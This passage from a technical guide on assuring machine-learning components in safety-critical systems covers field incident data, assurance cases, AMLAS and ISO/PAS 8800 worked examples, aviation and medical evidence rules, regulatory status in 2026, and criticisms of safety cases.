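Reports are also selective. Austin could count violations only where its buses had cameras, and it began looking for Waymo's cars after a case in another city was in the news. Companies can choose which favourable figures to publish, and critics can concentrate on the worst incidents. Even where reporting is a legal duty, events that nobody notices go unreported. An increase in reports can therefore mean that a system has become more dangerous or that more people are watching it.

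The system may also change while the data accumulate. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to Government Technology, but those miles could not reveal a fault introduced in the August release. Restarting the count after each update, as for a retrained network, avoids mixing data from different versions, but the next update may come before there is enough data to reveal rare failures.

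NHTSA also asked for the exact software version involved in each school-bus incident. If a company records the version for every encounter, including the uneventful ones, engineers can compare failure rates before and after an update. They can then combine data from versions that handle school buses the same way and start a new count when a change affects that behaviour.

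## Assurance cases and the rules on how much evidence is enough

Test results, proofs and field records support a safety decision only if somebody can explain why they apply to the system. Engineers write this explanation in an assurance case, often called a safety case. A regulator or manager then decides whether the evidence is enough, and most rules require more evidence when a failure could do more harm.

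### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case begins with a claim and states the context in which the claim should hold. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why the evidence supports them. Counter-evidence is anything that suggests the claim is false. Borg and colleagues wrote a case for SMIRK, the emergency-braking system from the opening section. A much simplified version might look like this.

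| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The component detects pedestrians reliably enough for the car to brake in time |
| Context | Single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian |
| Argument | The limit on misses follows from the hazard, and the component meets it for every important group of pedestrians |
| Evidence | Results on simulated images and in simulated drives |
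| Counter-evidence | In one group of images, the network missed more than one in five partly hidden pedestrians |

SMIRK's network reached a recall of 99.86% on one set of test images. This result supports the claim only if the labels are correct, the images resemble real road scenes, and the misses do not cluster in one dangerous group. Whoever writes the argument down has to state such conditions, and a reviewer can then check them one by one.

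Authors who find counter-evidence can change the system, narrow the claim or explain why the finding does not matter. For example, they can explain that almost all the child figures SMIRK's network missed stood beyond the required range. They should still keep this finding in the case for any team that later widens the operating domain.

### From a hazard to requirements on data and model

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build an assurance case while developing a learned component. Their method, from the University of York, has six stages:

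1. **Scoping:** Engineers take the system's safety requirements and decide which of them the component has to meet.
2. **Safety requirements:** They translate these into measurable requirements on the model's performance and robustness.
3. **Data management:** They specify, collect and check the data.
4. **Model learning:** They train several candidate models, choose one and record the reasons for their decisions.
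5. **Verification:** A sufficiently independent team checks the chosen model against every safety requirement.
6. **Deployment:** Engineers install the model, test the whole system and plan how it will respond to the model's errors.

At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a template for that part of the argument. If a check fails, they may have to return to any earlier stage, including the requirements. The examples in AMLAS form the following chain for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with the hazard added in the first row.

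| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian at the crossing |
| Requirement on the component | From 50 metres away, identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position |
| Performance of the model | Identify any person in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and locate them to within 5 pixels |
| Robustness of the model | Do so in all lighting conditions expected in use and whatever the person's pose |
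| Requirement on the images | Use the camera position planned for the car, and include sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and street lighting |
| Requirement on the labels | Record each pedestrian's position at the point closest to the road |

Each translation can lose part of the meaning. Another requirement in AMLAS is that the box a detector draws may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This sets no lower limit on the size, so on its own it would allow a box around only the person's legs. Under AMLAS, engineers therefore validate the requirements before relying on them. Experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and see whether it is safe. For the required accuracy of 0.93, a team could simulate one detector that misses 7% of people at random and another that also misses 7%, all of them in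 dark clothing. If a car using the second detector hits pedestrians, the requirement is too weak.

The amount of data required can also be very large. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector for 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. This gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, so even ten images of each would come to almost 170,000. AMLAS accepts that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, but it requires developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable.

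The verification team collects its own data, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail, and hides these data from the developers.

For deployment, engineers keep a log of the errors they expect and plan a response to each. They also monitor whether the assumptions behind the assurance case still hold. For example, if a pedestrian detector's case assumes daylight, the car has to measure the light level and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark. The case also needs evidence that drivers can take over in time.

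AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify them. If the hazard analysis left out the traffic behind the car, even a flawless AMLAS argument would not reveal the omission. The method also mainly covers models trained on labelled data before use, so a model that keeps learning in operation would need additional arguments.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

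ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers safety-related AI in production cars and other road vehicles except mopeds. It addresses inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full international standard. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

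*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, presents a worked example in which a self-driving vehicle uses a camera and a YOLO object detector to find road signs. The example focuses on stop signs and has three safety requirements for the component and two derived requirements for the model.

| Subject | Requirement |
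|---|---|
| Missed signs | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres |
| False detections | Report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames where there is none |
| Position | Place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Model performance | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| Model robustness | Keep this precision across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign |

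#### Whether the numbers follow from the hazard

The example derives the 95% from the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, the number of frames it needs for a decision, and its stopping distance. However, it does not give the permitted number of missed signs or the calculation, so a reviewer cannot check the result. Like the per-image limit for the aircraft braking system, the requirement can also be met even if misses cluster on particular signs.

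The limit on false detections allows errors in almost 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, that could be about 360 false stop signs an hour, so the rest of the vehicle has to filter out nearly all of them. The example mentions comparing detections with the vehicle's position from satellite navigation. The assurance case would need evidence that this filter works.

Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes in one score. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and raises no false alarms can score 0.90 and pass, although it misses the sign in 10% of frames, twice as many as the safety requirement permits. Hawkins notes that developers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, but the example gives no such justification. Keeping a separate minimum for recall would prevent such a detector from passing.

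#### Whether the data and tests fit the claim

The data consist of about 52,000 German images of 43 classes of sign, although the vehicle will drive in the UK. The developers removed signs that do not apply in the UK and argued that their camera was comparable to the vehicle's. Stop signs look much the same in both countries, so the German images are useful evidence about shape and colour. But the UK drives on the left, which changes where signs usually appear in the image. The set also lacks many British signs, while the example requires an equal number of samples for every sign in the British regulations, which define far more than 43.

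Another requirement is to have images of every viable combination of environmental conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obstruction and damage have three each, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The original set had 52,000 images for 43 classes, or about 1,200 per class on average, so it could not cover every combination for every class even if each image in a class showed a different one. However, some combinations may not be viable, and the developers added synthetic images, using mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. The example does not include the number of images for each combination.

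A separate team created the verification data and added difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The team tested the chosen model with increasing amounts of artificial haze, and the mean average precision stayed at or above 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. The example does not convert haze levels into metres of visibility, so nobody could use this result to decide when the vehicle should stop driving. It also sets a goal for the component to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but reports no results from human drivers.

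Hawkins calls the resulting argument compelling, but explains that the example covers one round of development and only some of the standard's requirements. The example demonstrates well how to connect hazards, requirements, data and tests, but it does not provide enough evidence to put this detector on British roads. That would require local images, a fog limit that the vehicle can measure, and tests of the integrated system.

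### How integrity levels set the amount of work

DO-178C (2011), the aviation standard for ordinary software, sets objectives for each assurance level. The severity of the worst failure determines the level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition that can change a decision by itself |
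| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set share |

The standard sets how hard engineers must look for faults. Level A has only slightly more objectives than level C, but it requires six times as many independent checks and much more thorough tests.

The last column is much less useful for a neural network. A single image passes through nearly all the code that runs the network, so one test can cover almost every statement yet give almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next image. AMLAS mentions tests that count how many neurons a set of inputs activates, but warns that this is not strictly comparable to code coverage. For a learned component, a stricter level has to require other things, such as a lower limit on failures in each condition, more test data and a more independent test team.

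### Model influence and decision consequence

Engineers who use computer models to design or assess medical devices often decide how much evidence a model needs by asking how much a decision depends on it (its influence) and how much harm a wrong decision could do (its consequence). The method comes from the engineering society ASME's standard V&V 40 (2018), whose committee is now called VVUQ 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it for AI in a January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*.

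| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low influence** | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |
| **Medium influence** | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| **High influence** | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

The FDA's draft has seven steps. The team states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role and assesses the risk with the two factors. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. If the model is not adequate, the team can collect more evidence, improve the model or reduce the model's influence on the decision by adding other information.

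The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) applies a similar principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use. If people fully and independently verify a tool's outputs, the tool may not need formal qualification. If they rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the evidence for the tool has to match the risk.

#### The same model as adviser and as sole decider

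In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which trial participants have a low risk of it. These participants go home after the dose, while the others stay in hospital for 24 hours. The model's prediction alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so both influence and consequence are high.

If everyone instead stays in hospital and the model only helps nurses decide whom to check first, a reaction is just as dangerous, but the nurses can still catch it. To illustrate the difference in evidence with invented figures, suppose the team accepts at most one reaction without timely treatment per 1,000 participants whom the model rates as low risk.

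| | Adviser | Sole decider |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions that staff treat in time | 95% | None |
| Highest tolerable share of reactions among low-risk participants | 2% | 0.1% |
| Low-risk participants without a reaction needed for 95% confidence | 150 | 3,000 |

If the model only advises staff, its acceptable error rate is 20 times as high, because staff miss only one reaction in 20. The required number of participants falls by a factor of 20. Few drug trials could supply 3,000 low-risk participants, so the team might do better to change the design, for example by having participants wear a monitor at home that alerts a doctor.

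The adviser's number assumes that the model does not affect the nurses' attention. If the nurses rarely check the people it rates as low risk and catch only half of the reactions in this group, the tolerable share falls to 0.2%, and the team needs about 1,500 participants. A form can list the model's influence as low even when staff do whatever the model suggests. The assurance case for an adviser therefore needs evidence about the staff it advises as well as about the model.

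The grid uses ranks, like the risk matrices criticised earlier, so a team cannot work out from a rating of "high risk" whether it needs 300 tests or 30,000. Teams can use the grid to decide where to put most of their effort, but they need a safety target to calculate the number of tests.

### Where the rules stand in October 2026

#### Aviation

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

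EASA sorts AI into four levels by the role people play. Level 0 systems automate the collection and analysis of information, with no link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems can decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. These levels resemble the influence side of the grid and do not measure harm by themselves. An error by a Level 1 system that helps a crew choose an emergency landing site could cause more harm than an error by a Level 3 system that sorts baggage.

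EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June, with comments due by August 12. Issue 03 adds Level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and covers two more techniques, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The paper is guidance to prepare for later rules.

Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard on developing aircraft systems with machine learning. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the US are writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International (2025) then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. Supporting information and use cases should follow by mid-2027. In the meantime, EASA suggests that aviation authorities hold early,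 non-binding discussions with applicants about the system's purpose, its limits and the evidence for it, which can prevent late surprises.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not set a failure rate that every system must meet, so engineers have to derive one for each use.

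An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products under EU product-safety law, including many medical devices. On May 19, 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

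Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own safety laws, and the EU will write the Act's requirements into those laws. For aviation, NPA 2025-07 responds to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Existing product-safety and aviation law still applies, so the postponement does not make an unsafe system acceptable before 2027.

#### US defence

In the US defence claims-based framework, a programme states its claims about a system and collects evidence for each one. The evidence needed depends on the claim and on what would happen if it were false. For a vehicle's pedestrian detector, a claim about the miss rate in fog would need labelled images, and a claim that drivers respond to warnings would need tests with drivers. A programme must also run the integrated-system tests described in the section on layered testing, whatever it claims.

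### Criticisms of assurance cases

People who have to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, warned of this confirmation bias in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She prefers analyses in which engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

On September 2, 2006, shortly after its safety case was completed, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. He recommended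 keeping the method but making the documents shorter and renaming them "risk cases".

Defenders of assurance cases reply that authors can deliberately search for counter-evidence. For every claim, they list the reasons it could be false, then either remove each doubt with evidence or state that it remains. For the stop-sign detector, one doubt would be that British streets differ from German ones, and a test on British images could settle it. This is a good remedy, but a team under pressure to release a product may list only the doubts it can already answer. Somebody outside the team should therefore add to the list, and the case should record who raised each doubt.

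Another criticism is that nobody can calculate how confident to be in the whole argument. Suppose that a case depends on ten claims and its writers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If all ten depend on the same test data and are true or false together, it is 95%, and in the worst case it is 50%. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway showed in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) that published methods for such calculations can give implausible results.

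The criticism applies to a single score for the whole case. Engineers can still calculate an upper limit on a failure rate from independent tests, but they have no similar calculation for whether they have overlooked a hazard. A combined score would hide this difference. It is better to report the test result with its confidence level and, separately, the judgements it depends on.

Critics also warn that companies may treat compliance with a process as proof of safety. A team could meet every documentation requirement, hold every review and still train a network that misses people in wheelchairs. In the stop-sign example, every data requirement has an entry that looks satisfactory, but some entries cover only part of the requirement. Process records are useful, though, when they support a particular result. For example, a log showing that developers never saw the verification images is a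 reason to trust the measured miss rate, but it would be little evidence of safety without that measurement.

The people who write an assurance case often work for the company that wants to sell the system. They know the system best and can see weaknesses that an outsider might miss, but they also have a reason to play those weaknesses down. In AMLAS, the independence of verification depends on how critical the model is, and ranges from using separate data to using separate teams or organisations. Formal independence is not enough. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do that job properly. Reviewers need access to the raw results, time to repeat some of the tests, and the authority to delay a release.

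### Whether assurance cases find faults

There is little direct evidence that writing an assurance case makes a system safer. William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) and found faulty reasoning in them. Their work shows that reviewers can find weak arguments once they are written down, but that writing them down did not prevent the mistakes.

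David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill looked for broader evidence in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). They reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, then collected the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits of assurance cases. Neither study measured whether systems with an assurance case have fewer dangerous faults than comparable systems without one.

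Such a comparison would be difficult because companies tend to write assurance cases for their most dangerous systems, which they also test more. In a smaller but still informative experiment, researchers could plant ten faults in the development records of a pedestrian detector, such as duplicate recordings in the training and test sets, or a limit on misses that assumes stronger brakes than the car has. Half of the reviewers would receive the records with an assurance case and half without one. If the first group found more faults in the same time, the case would have helped. If it found fewer, the reviewers may have trusted the written argument and stopped looking.
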